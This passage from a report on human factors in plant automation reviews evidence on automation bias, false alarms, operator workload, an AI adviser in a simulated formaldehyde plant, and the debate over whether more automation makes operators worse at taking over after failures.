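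Little of the published evidence concerns plant operators who receive wrong advice from modern AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. One of its main examples is medical diagnosis. Stein says direct evidence on AI in nuclear safety reviews is limited because the tools are so new. Those reviewers also have months to examine a document, while control room crews may have minutes to act. The companies' accounts of Port Arthur, Fadhili and Ruwais do not report what operators did when the software was wrong.

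The AutoCAMS design would suit a full-scope simulator. Licensed crews could work with an adviser that gives a long series of correct diagnoses and then a plausible wrong one, while other crews face the same fault without help. Comparing the two groups would show how many errors the adviser caused, as well as how many the crews failed to prevent.

### Ignoring good advice

Operators can also reject or ignore automation when it is right, which researchers call disuse. False alarms are an obvious cause. Because upsets are rare, even a fairly accurate early-warning system can produce mostly false warnings.

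Suppose steam pressure dips in 10 hours out of 1,000. The system predicts nine of the ten dips but also gives a false warning in 5% of the other 990 hours, or about 50 times. Only about 15% of its warnings are real. An operator who dismisses them all will be right about 85% of the time, but will miss all nine dips the system predicted.

A better response is to check each warning. At two minutes per check, 59 warnings in 1,000 hours are no burden. But if a plant installs 100 such predictions, each equally prone to false warnings, the operator will get about six warnings an hour and spend 12 minutes of each hour checking them. Because so few checks find anything, the operator will understandably start to skip some at some point. Operators in such a plant will find it hard to follow EPRI's rule that they should assume every alarm is real.

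Operators who routinely carry on after an alarm can also stop treating it as a signal to act. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes let the petrol rise above the "high" alarm, and occasionally above the "high-high" alarm, because the depot was short of storage space. The written procedures did not say when this was acceptable. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to act, but they had learned that some alarms did not require action.

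In some settings, disuse is more common than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants made a decision, received a recommendation from a decision-support system and could then change their answer. Participants in both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, which they did in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured people's willingness to switch answers, so it cannot show how months of false alarms would affect an operator.

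Engineers can reduce false warnings by making the system wait for stronger signs of trouble, but it will miss more real upsets. In the steam example, a stricter setting might predict seven dips instead of nine and give five false warnings instead of 50. But if operators act on every warning from the stricter setting and only half of those from the more sensitive one, they will respond to seven dips with the stricter setting and only four or five with the other.

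## Mental workload and how AI changes it

Operators need time to check an AI adviser's warnings, and whether they have it depends on their other work. People perform worse when their mental workload is too high or too low, and automation can cause both in a single shift.

### Too much and too little

An overloaded operator focuses on one problem, leaves other displays unread and forgets half-finished steps. For example, someone struggling to restore cooling to a chemical reactor may forget that the feed is still running. Having too little to do causes the problems Bainbridge described. The operator's attention wanders during hours of steady readings, and when an upset occurs, their picture of the plant is out of date.

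Automation tends to lower the average workload without lowering the peak. Suppose an operator running a plant by hand has 30 minutes of work in a normal hour, and an upset brings 12 minutes of work that must be done in 10. Automation then takes over most of the routine work, leaving the operator 5 minutes of work an hour. It cannot handle the upset, so the operator still has those 12 minutes of work and needs another 3 to find out what the automation was doing. The workload falls from 50% to 8% of the available time in a normal hour but rises from 120% to 150% during the upset.

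Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe how operators in highly automated plants monitor for long periods, partly out of the loop, until an alarm suddenly makes their role critical.

An AI adviser could ease the peak in workload if it warns early. With ten minutes' notice, the operator in the example would have 20 minutes to handle the upset instead of 10. Even if reading and checking the advice added 5 minutes of work, the total of 20 minutes would just fit. If the advice arrived only with the alarm, the operator would have to do that work in 10 minutes, unless the advice saved more time than it took to check.

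### Measuring workload

The usual questionnaire for mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and the simplest overall score is the average of the six. Suppose one operator rates everything at 30, while another rates mental demand and time pressure at 80 and the other four at 5. The second operator's score is (80 + 80 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 6, which is also 30. The overall score therefore hides the difference in mental demand and time pressure, which is the difference that matters most at a console.

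Because people fill in the form afterwards, they can forget a two-minute peak in an otherwise quiet hour. They also know the outcome by then, so someone who has just overheated a reactor may rate the work as harder than someone who did the same work and saved the reactor. Researchers also score the form in different ways. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, print a formula that takes the square root of the average, so scores calculated that way can't be compared with ordinary ones.

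Instantaneous ratings avoid the memory problem because the experimenter asks people for a single number, usually from 1 to 5, while they work. This can catch a peak in workload, but it also interrupts people at that moment, and the busiest may answer carelessly or not at all.

A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The participant responds to something unrelated while running the plant, and slow or missed responses suggest that the main job is taking up most of their attention. However, the extra task adds to the workload, and some participants may neglect the plant to do well at it, a risk few plant managers would accept on a real shift.

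Researchers also record signals from the body. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a watch can record heart rate, and eye-tracking glasses record where people look and how wide their pupils are. These measurements are continuous and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the task, but they are hard to interpret. Pupils respond to light as well as to effort, and a long look at one display may mean deep thought, interest or confusion. Amazu and colleagues point out that glasses and EEG caps are also too intrusive for daily use.

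### Approving actions or stopping them

In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, student novices ran an emergency procedure on a simulated nuclear plant. They worked alone at a touchscreen, with automation carrying out steps of the procedure. Each participant tried both management by consent (approving actions) and management by exception (stopping them). The NASA-TLX comparison covered 35 people:

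| Scale | Consent | Exception | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 37.0 | 38.6 | +0.3 |
| Physical demand | 17.3 | 21.9 | +0.8 |
| Time pressure | 19.1 | 28.1 | +1.5 |
| Effort | 20.7 | 25.8 | +0.8 |
| Frustration | 18.5 | 18.0 | −0.1 |
| Poor performance | 20.7 | 20.3 | −0.1 |
| **Overall** | **22.2** | **25.4** | **+3.2** |

The difference in the overall score was not significant, but the rise in time pressure was, and it remains significant after correcting for testing all six scales. That rise accounts for nearly half of the overall difference. A likely reason is that the operator sets the pace under consent, whereas under exception the automation sets it, and an operator who wants to stop a bad action has to recognise it before the automation carries it out.

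On the secondary task, however, participants responded about a fifth faster under management by exception, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. Both findings could be true, since a person can have fewer things to do and still feel hurried. But a designer would choose management by exception based on the secondary task alone and management by consent based on time pressure alone.

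Participants also gave instantaneous workload ratings for three kinds of work. Under management by consent, they found watching for a change the most demanding (1.59) and carrying out an action the least (1.24). Management by exception raised the ratings for carrying out actions and checking readings, but not for watching. All the averages were below 2, and the NASA-TLX scores were also low. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how either arrangement affects someone close to overload.

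Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, report similar results from two simulator studies for the NRC. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews. More automation did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, management by exception increased time pressure and overall workload, especially on the simpler tasks, though it sped up some responses. EEG, heart measurements and other physiological signals also showed effects that the ratings missed, which is the argument for using several measures at once, but each added measure is another chance to find a difference by luck. Gerry Matthews worked on both this research and the touchscreen experiment, so the two are not fully independent.

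Neither set of results shows how automation compares with none. For that, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* looks back to an earlier experiment in which novices ran a similar procedure without automation. Overall workload was 30.9 there, against 22.5 under management by consent. (The second figure differs slightly from the one in the table because this comparison included a couple more people.)

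The gap is significant, but the experiments differed in other ways. The earlier participants worked in crews of three, and their steps were grouped by type instead of following the natural order. The panels and tasks were similar but not identical. A second questionnaire suggests that the crew mattered a great deal. Participants rated the demand of listening to speech at 69.9 in the earlier study and 10.2 in the later one, by far the largest difference on the form. Working alone, rather than automation, explains that difference.

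Mental demand hardly differed, at 39.0 without automation and 38.1 with it. The overall workload score was lower with automation, mainly because participants reported less frustration and time pressure and rated their own performance better, though automation may not have caused the whole drop.

The NRC programme had a similar difficulty comparing old and new controls. In its fourth experiment, formerly licensed operators ran a scenario on a full-scale simulator with analogue panels and on a digital simulator that reproduced only part of the job. A former operator on the research team played the supervisor to keep the crews' experience as alike as possible. But the simulators differed in both scale and type of control, so a difference in workload would not show the effect of replacing a plant's switches with touchscreens.

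### The formaldehyde plant

The most detailed experiment on an AI adviser and workload in chemical processing used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Researchers in Italy, Ireland and Austria ran it with European Union funding. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral students and professors. They received 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures.

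The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first had a list of white alarms and a paper booklet of procedures. The second had the same booklet, but its alarms were yellow, orange or red according to priority. The third had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen, where clicking on an alarm brought up the steps for dealing with it. The fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. Comparing each group with the one before it should show what each addition contributed.

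The adviser used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, to identify the likely fault, often before an alarm sounded. It weighted the value of each action's outcome under each fault by the probability of that fault, and recommended the action with the highest total. It then displayed a shortened procedure. If a step involved setting a valve, a reinforcement-learning program suggested an exact setting. As a safeguard, the adviser showed that setting only if it fell within the range given by the probabilistic model, and otherwise showed just the range.

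Each participant faced three faults, in order of difficulty:

- **Pressure control**: the automatic pressure controller on the methanol tank failed. The participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand, because falling pressure could let in air and create a flammable mixture.
- **Nitrogen supply**: the main nitrogen source failed. The backup started slowly, so the participant also had to slow the pump that was emptying the tank.
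- **Reactor temperature**: a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms. Someone in the field had to make the repair, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test.

Everyone met the faults in the same order, so the hardest came when people were both most tired and most practised. The researchers collected NASA-TLX scores, eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and a log of every action at the console. They measured situation awareness with SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding of the situation, and SPAM, in which a researcher asks questions during the test and scores the answers.

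*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the last two groups. People with the adviser took their first action sooner, recovered faster, had fewer alarms, followed the prescribed settings more closely and reported less workload. However, the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The paper shows these differences mostly as charts of rescaled averages, and the significance tests it reports are for links between measures, so it is hard to tell how much lower the workload was with the adviser, or whether the difference was more than chance.

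The physical signs of workload were mixed. People with the adviser had smaller pupils and a slower pulse, which would suggest easier work, but they also had higher skin conductance, which usually accompanies arousal.

### Two versions of one result

A preprint of that paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), reports lower overall performance with the AI adviser, while the journal version reports higher overall performance.

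The journal version is more believable. Both versions base overall performance on how quickly people recovered from the fault, and in both the AI group recovered faster, so a lower score for that group would make little sense. In the scenario-by-scenario tests in *Managing the unexpected*, overall performance was also better with AI on the first two faults.

The findings on situation awareness remained inconsistent after publication. In both versions, the abstract reports that it rose with AI, but the results section reports that it fell. The scoring may explain part of this contradiction. A SART score is normally understanding minus the difference between the demands of the situation and the attention available. Both versions leave out understanding and give the formula as demand minus attention, so a lower score would mean better situation awareness.

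The questions participants were asked are a bigger problem. According to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, researchers asked most participants which of two alarms they should verify first, and why. For participants with the adviser, the paper instead lists a question about what the adviser's message was about. Someone could answer that well by reading the message, without knowing much about the plant. The experiment therefore does not show whether the adviser raised or lowered situation awareness.

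The group sizes are also inconsistent. Both versions report 47 participants but list groups of 23 and 25, which makes 48, and the original design would give 46. An error of one or two people would hardly change the averages, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

### What happened in the alarm flood

Amazu and colleagues compared the groups on each fault separately, using console logs from 87 participants. On the first two faults, people with the adviser reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms. On the second, they also set the pump more accurately and kept the plant in a safer state.

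In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Failure rates did not differ significantly on any of the three faults. Nearly everyone succeeded on the first fault anyway, so the adviser had almost no failures to prevent there.

Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group became less accurate in the flood and reported more workload. The journal paper gives a plausible reason. To keep the reactor's temperature down, the program recommended cooling settings that kept rising and falling, and participants had to follow these changes by hand while dealing with the alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software make such adjustments itself or leaving the fault to the operator. An AI controller would follow the changing settings better, but it would also leave the operator with a plant whose settings had been changing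 every few moments.

Coloured alarms made a clearer difference than the AI here. In the flood, significantly fewer people failed with coloured alarms than with white ones. This was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it could be a fluke, but seven of the 31 were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Two statistical models estimated each group's chance of success in the flood:

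| Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Paper | No | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured | Paper | No | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured | Screen | No | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured | Screen | Yes | 31% | 45% |

In both models, people with white alarms did worst. The AI group came third in one model and first in the other. Each group had only about 20 people, which is too few to tell which model is right.

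Observers' notes help explain why the adviser did not help more. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many people given the adviser preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read the full procedures. Several did not notice its suggestions at first, and others skipped steps while following it. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted. They became confused, did worse and gave up on the AI.

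The adviser thus added work as well as reducing it. Two participants who closely followed its suggested settings recovered faster than the people the researchers compared them with, but they also rated it as a greater additional load. One person who used the on-screen procedures instead, and failed, gave the AI a higher trust score than a comparison partner who had followed it and recovered. Abbas and colleagues think that person believed the AI would have led to a better outcome. These comparisons are between individuals, so they suggest explanations but don't test them.

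Simpler advice also failed during the alarm flood. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the others. An adviser that adds another message to the screen faces the same difficulty, however good the message is.

Older work on nuclear plants looks more favourable. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With it, they made 25% fewer errors, took 25% less time to decide and reported less mental workload. Finding a procedure is a well-defined job that software can take over almost entirely, whereas in the formaldehyde plant the participant still had to carry out the advice. Another system, designed for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency, cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests, but this is a poor guide to workload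 because the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

### Predicting trouble from console logs

If workload peaks are brief and sensors are intrusive, a plant might look for signs of overload in data it already has. A distributed control system can record when an operator acknowledges an alarm, opens a display or changes a setting. Amazu and colleagues used such records from the formaldehyde experiment to predict whether each participant would deal with the fault successfully.

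Their better model, the Bayesian network, estimated how likely each pattern of activity was among people who succeeded and among people who failed. It was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the logistic regression and 72% for predicting success every time. The Bayesian network identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were correct.

The number of alarms was the most informative measurement for predicting failure, followed by which of the three faults the person faced. How quickly the person took the first action did not help predict failure. This weakens the case for the adviser, because faster reactions were among its clearest benefits.

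These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a real shift. The model used the total number of alarms in each test, which nobody knows until the test is over. In the third scenario, the researchers also defined failure as reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so the alarm count partly reflects the outcome being predicted. Operators in a control room would also have no label telling them that an upset matches the third scenario.

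Predicting failure is also different from measuring workload, because a person may fail from overload or from misunderstanding the fault with plenty of time to spare. Adding questionnaire scores to the regression linked failure to higher workload and lower situation awareness, but people gave those ratings after seeing how the test had gone. Amazu and colleagues also describe an attempt at Norway's Halden research facility to classify workload from speech and console activity. The best methods were right 61% of the time for a crew and about 72% of the time when trained on a single operator.

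Abbas and colleagues tried to predict failure while the test was still running. Their model sorted each second of the log into one of three states, one of which appeared only for people who later failed. They report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood, with predictions often coming well before the failure. But they identified the failure state by comparing the model's output with the same participants' outcomes, so a new group of operators would be a harder test.

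Abbas and colleagues propose that the software step in when it predicts an operator is about to fail. It might suggest an action to the operator, alert the supervisor, or offer to take over the adjustment. They acknowledge that alerting a supervisor raises ethical questions. Operators who know they are being assessed may also use the console differently. An offer to take over would reach the operator at the busiest moment of the shift, adding another message to read and decide on.

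## Taking over when automation fails

Operators have to take over when a controller breaks down or reaches the limit of what it can correct. Their success depends on how early they notice the problem and how well they already understand the state of the plant. Experiments with students suggest that more automation makes people worse at taking over. The main experiment with licensed nuclear crews did not find this effect, and researchers disagree about why.

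### A hidden leak

To take over, an operator has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Honeywell's *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I* describes a similar cycle of orienting, evaluating and acting. Early mistakes affect the later steps. For example, an operator who overlooks a reading will evaluate the wrong situation. Each action also changes the plant, so the cycle starts again.

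Suppose a controller holds the water in a tank at a level of 50% by adjusting the inlet valve. A pipe leading out of the tank starts to leak, and the leak slowly grows. For ten minutes the controller opens the valve further to replace the lost water, and the level stays at 50%. Then the valve is fully open, and the level starts to fall at a steady 6 percentage points a minute. Five minutes later it reaches 20%, and the safety system trips the plant. An operator watching only the level has five minutes to prevent the trip, while one watching the valve has up to fifteen.

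After noticing the problem, suppose the operator needs 90 seconds to understand it, 30 seconds to decide and 60 seconds to isolate the leaking pipe. The result depends on what the operator noticed:

| First sign noticed | Time since leak began | Leak isolated | Level by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve unusually far open | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 50% |
| Level down to 44% | 11 minutes | 14 minutes | 26% |
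| Low-level alarm at 35% | 12.5 minutes | Too late | Plant trips at 15 minutes |

An operator who has not been following the controller may need another minute to work out what it has been doing. This delay makes no difference to the level if the operator noticed the valve early, but if they noticed only when the level reached 44%, the plant trips just as they finish isolating the pipe.

The operator spends half of the three minutes understanding the problem. A falling level could mean a leak, a weak supply, heavier demand or a faulty gauge. When the valve is wide open, a strong inflow means the supply is fine and the water must be going somewhere, while a weak inflow makes the supply the more likely problem.

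Isolating the pipe may also shut down equipment that depends on it, so a controlled shutdown is sometimes the better decision. If the operator does isolate the pipe, the level will rise quickly because the inlet valve is still wide open. The controller may close the valve too late because of the error it accumulated while the level was low, unless it has protection against this buildup. The operator may have to close the valve by hand and return it to automatic once the level is steady.

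### The out-of-the-loop problem

When automation runs a process, operators can lose track of it and be slower or less accurate when they have to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, an engineer known for work on situation awareness, points out that operators can lose track of either the plant or the automation. For example, an operator who knows the tank is at 50% but doesn't know the valve is almost fully open has lost track of the automation.

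In a classic study, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then had it fail. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the loss of awareness, including poor vigilance, complacency, lost skill and changes in the feedback people receive. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. A car passenger sees the same streets as the driver but may be unable to find the way back, because the passenger never had to decide where to turn.

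The experiment showed that poor awareness and slow decisions went together, but not that one caused the other. The participants were students doing a single task. Plant operators have other work competing for their attention, which could make the problem worse, though their years of experience could reduce it.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

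Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by result, treating conditions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. For example, four conditions make six pairs. If five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

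The averages were:

| As automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on side tasks, in routine running | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The improvement in routine performance is well supported, but the other results are much less certain. Only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown found that people did worse after more automation. The workload results were even more mixed, and two experiments found that more automation increased workload. The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which are tests for effects only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, leaving only the result for routine performance below the usual 5%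 threshold.

Tau also shows how consistent an effect is, not how large. An experiment with two conditions scores 1 or −1 for any significant difference, whether people lost two seconds or two minutes. An experiment too small to detect a difference scores 0. A plant manager therefore can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how much longer a takeover will take.

In the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions, more automation went with better routine performance (average tau +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they are better prepared when the automation fails. This would be a reason for an AI adviser to diagnose a fault but leave the operator to work out the response.

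However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. In one, the AutoCAMS work on the simulated space capsule, the degree of automation made little difference to how many students followed a wrong diagnosis, but it did affect how well they managed without the aid afterwards. The boundary is plausible but needs testing elsewhere.

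Onnasch and colleagues also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to bring some risk to performance after a breakdown, so they doubted the simple advice that a medium degree is best, which the NRC staff review of function allocation found to be common. They recommended instead that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where takeovers are a serious concern.

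### Licensed crews at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions using data from a 2002 experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The Halden research programme in Norway had run the experiment for another purpose. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system, software that leads operators through a procedure and can carry out some of its steps. Each crew worked with four versions, from manual to highly automated.

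Skraaning and Jamieson later described the test scenarios in more detail. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve excess pressure. One pilot valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve in the same line. Then a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump trip, made the relief system operate again. The crew had to close the block valve quickly, before the plant lost coolant and its temperature fell too fast. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically and the relief system opened once more. Each of the four scenarios had a different stuck valve and a different disturbance.

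Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Automation level accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores but had no significant effect on workload, response time or how well crews handled the failure.

The operators had a less favourable view. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) found that when the automation did more, crews rated their cooperation with it as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with the procedures. Both results were statistically significant and fit the lumberjack effect.

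### The dispute over the Halden result

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a fair test. Their strongest objection was that a valve failed in the experiment while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation that people rely on, which here was the procedure system. A more automated aid that still works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the lack of harm would be no surprise.

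The objection is sound, but the distinction is less clear in practice. The stuck valve also kept the procedure system from continuing, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to manage without the automation at that point, even though it had not broken down. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure, whatever caused it.

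Jamieson and Skraaning also changed how they classified the experiment's performance result. In 2018 they listed it as routine performance and had no entry for a return to manual control. In 2020 they treated it as performance after a failure and said the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues point out that an experiment needs both measures to show whether better routine performance comes with worse performance after a failure.

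The awareness measure is another weak point. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers scored how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had missed earlier. With the leaking tank, for example, an operator who had ignored the inlet valve for ten minutes might still correctly say afterwards that it had been important.

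Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators were not judging a single event from memory. They also say that no awareness measure has been properly validated for process control. Freezing a simulator to ask questions can disrupt the work, and an earlier Halden method that scored eye movements was too labour-intensive. These are reasonable grounds for choosing the questionnaire, but they don't show that it measured what operators knew at the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that automation improved awareness, and no evidence that automation reduced it.

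Eight crews are also very few for showing that an effect is absent. Skraaning and Jamieson point to a second analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments and had a 94% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter when a crew has only a minute to spare.

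Endsley also suggested that crews may have learned to expect a stuck valve, since every scenario had one. If so, the experiment would be weak evidence about how people handle a failure that surprises them. In the AutoCAMS experiments, one early failure made students much more careful. But Skraaning and Jamieson report that the crews did not simply learn the answer, since some never discovered that they should close the block valve and others took very different amounts of time to do it.

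The two sides also disagree about the operators' own ratings. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight because they address the out-of-the-loop problem directly. Skraaning and Jamieson warn that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. Crews may also have found the automation harder to work with and made up for it with extra effort. That should have raised their workload ratings, but the experiment found no significant effect on them.

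### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning's main explanation for the conflicting results is that simple experiments do not predict how professionals perform complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that one of the four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains no experiment in which more automation made professionals worse at taking over.

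This is a serious gap, but it does not show that professionals are immune. Some of these experiments had as few as three people in each condition. Onnasch and colleagues found that expertise made no difference to the overall pattern, although four experiments are too few to settle that. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often cite lost awareness as a cause, and those crews were professionals. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody investigates takeovers that go well.

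Experience could help operators take over. An operator who knows how a tank normally behaves needs less time to recognise a leak. Operators can also learn when to expect trouble. In most laboratory experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who runs such experiments, says this is a major limitation. In the military and aviation settings Loft has observed, people learn which conditions make automation unreliable and can prepare to step in.

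Working in a crew could also help, since a colleague may notice what the operator has missed. Another simulator experiment gives a little evidence that crew work isn't the whole explanation. In 2002 the French power company EDF tested people working alone with automated procedures. The automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Judging by the analysis, though, there were only about six participants, and they did not have to use the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning note that most were engineers rather than licensed operators, although their summary table lists them as licensed operators.

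The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its methods with novices in three experiments, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators. It started with novices because, as Watkins and colleagues explain, real operators can reach a good outcome by many different routes, which makes their results hard to compare in a controlled experiment. Novices are useful for studying small, well-defined tasks, such as how quickly someone detects a changing reading. They are poor stand-ins for studying how operators diagnose an unfamiliar fault, because that depends on knowledge novices do not have.

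A direct test would give students and licensed operators the same automation, the same failure and enough training to run a simple plant. Half of each group would work alone and half in crews. This design would separate the effects of expertise and teamwork, which most existing experiments cannot do.

### Do levels of automation describe real work?

The dispute also concerns whether a scale of automation levels, like those described under function allocation, can predict anything about a complex plant. Jamieson and Skraaning think researchers should consider abandoning such scales. A real control room contains many controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences, which operators use in different combinations, so a single number for the whole arrangement may mean very little.

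Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the degree of automation in six scenarios from a 1998 Halden experiment. Experts had designed the scenarios and classified each as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for a formula that would reproduce those classifications from the simulator's records, using how often controllers and protection systems acted, how long they were active, and how often operators took over from them by hand. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could come out as high or low.

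Practitioners have had similar trouble. A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had defined strict levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that did not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Opinions at one workshop are weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had tried using the levels.

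Defenders of the scales think they should be improved rather than replaced. David Kaber, who helped develop one of them, accepts that the scales' predictions have been inconsistent but considers the scales handy and the best guidance available. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some concerns about using it in design. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep using a model that predicts badly.

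The two sides are partly talking about different uses of a scale. It can help a design team specify whether software may cut a reactor's feed without approval, but it may not predict how long the operator will take to recover if the software gets it wrong. The meta-analysis supports such predictions only as a general tendency, and mostly for students. A plant has to test its own crews to find out whether they can isolate a leak in five minutes.

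### Different ways for automation to fail

In many experiments, the automation simply stops working or gives a wrong answer without explanation. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They propose a classification, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, also sets out. Applied to the leaking tank, it might look like this:

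| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses a function or produces a wrong output | The level controller loses power |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed but has bad inputs, exceeds its design limits or hides a fault elsewhere | The controller keeps the level steady and hides the leak |
| Interaction breakdown | The design misleads operators or stops them from acting | The controller changes mode without telling the operator |
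| Human or organisational slip | People set up or use the automation wrongly, often because of poor training or design | A technician leaves the controller in manual after a repair |

An elementary failure may be easier to notice, since a failed controller can trigger its own alarm. In a systemic failure, every part of the automation may report that it is working normally. The stuck gauge at Buncefield is another example, because the alarms that depended on it never received a high reading. Skraaning cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the flight-control software worked as its designers intended but received unreliable data.

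Aviation also has a close parallel to the hidden leak. In 2001 an Air Transat airliner lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic and glided to an airfield in the Azores. The specialist Randall Mumaw cites it as a case in which an active automatic system hid a component's failure.

Few experiments have tested systemic failures. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, Kanaan and Donmez's review of research on automated driving found only two studies that did. Most used hidden or unexpected changes of mode. These findings support the complaint that systemic failures are neglected, but weaken Skraaning and Jamieson's earlier suggestion that researchers test almost only sudden loss of function.

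The categories overlap, and critics have proposed others. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to include the whole system of people and machines around the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that this would make every bad outcome an automation failure, leaving experimenters with nothing specific to test. Endsley objected that there was no evidence that people respond differently to each category. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and are trying to find out whether they do.

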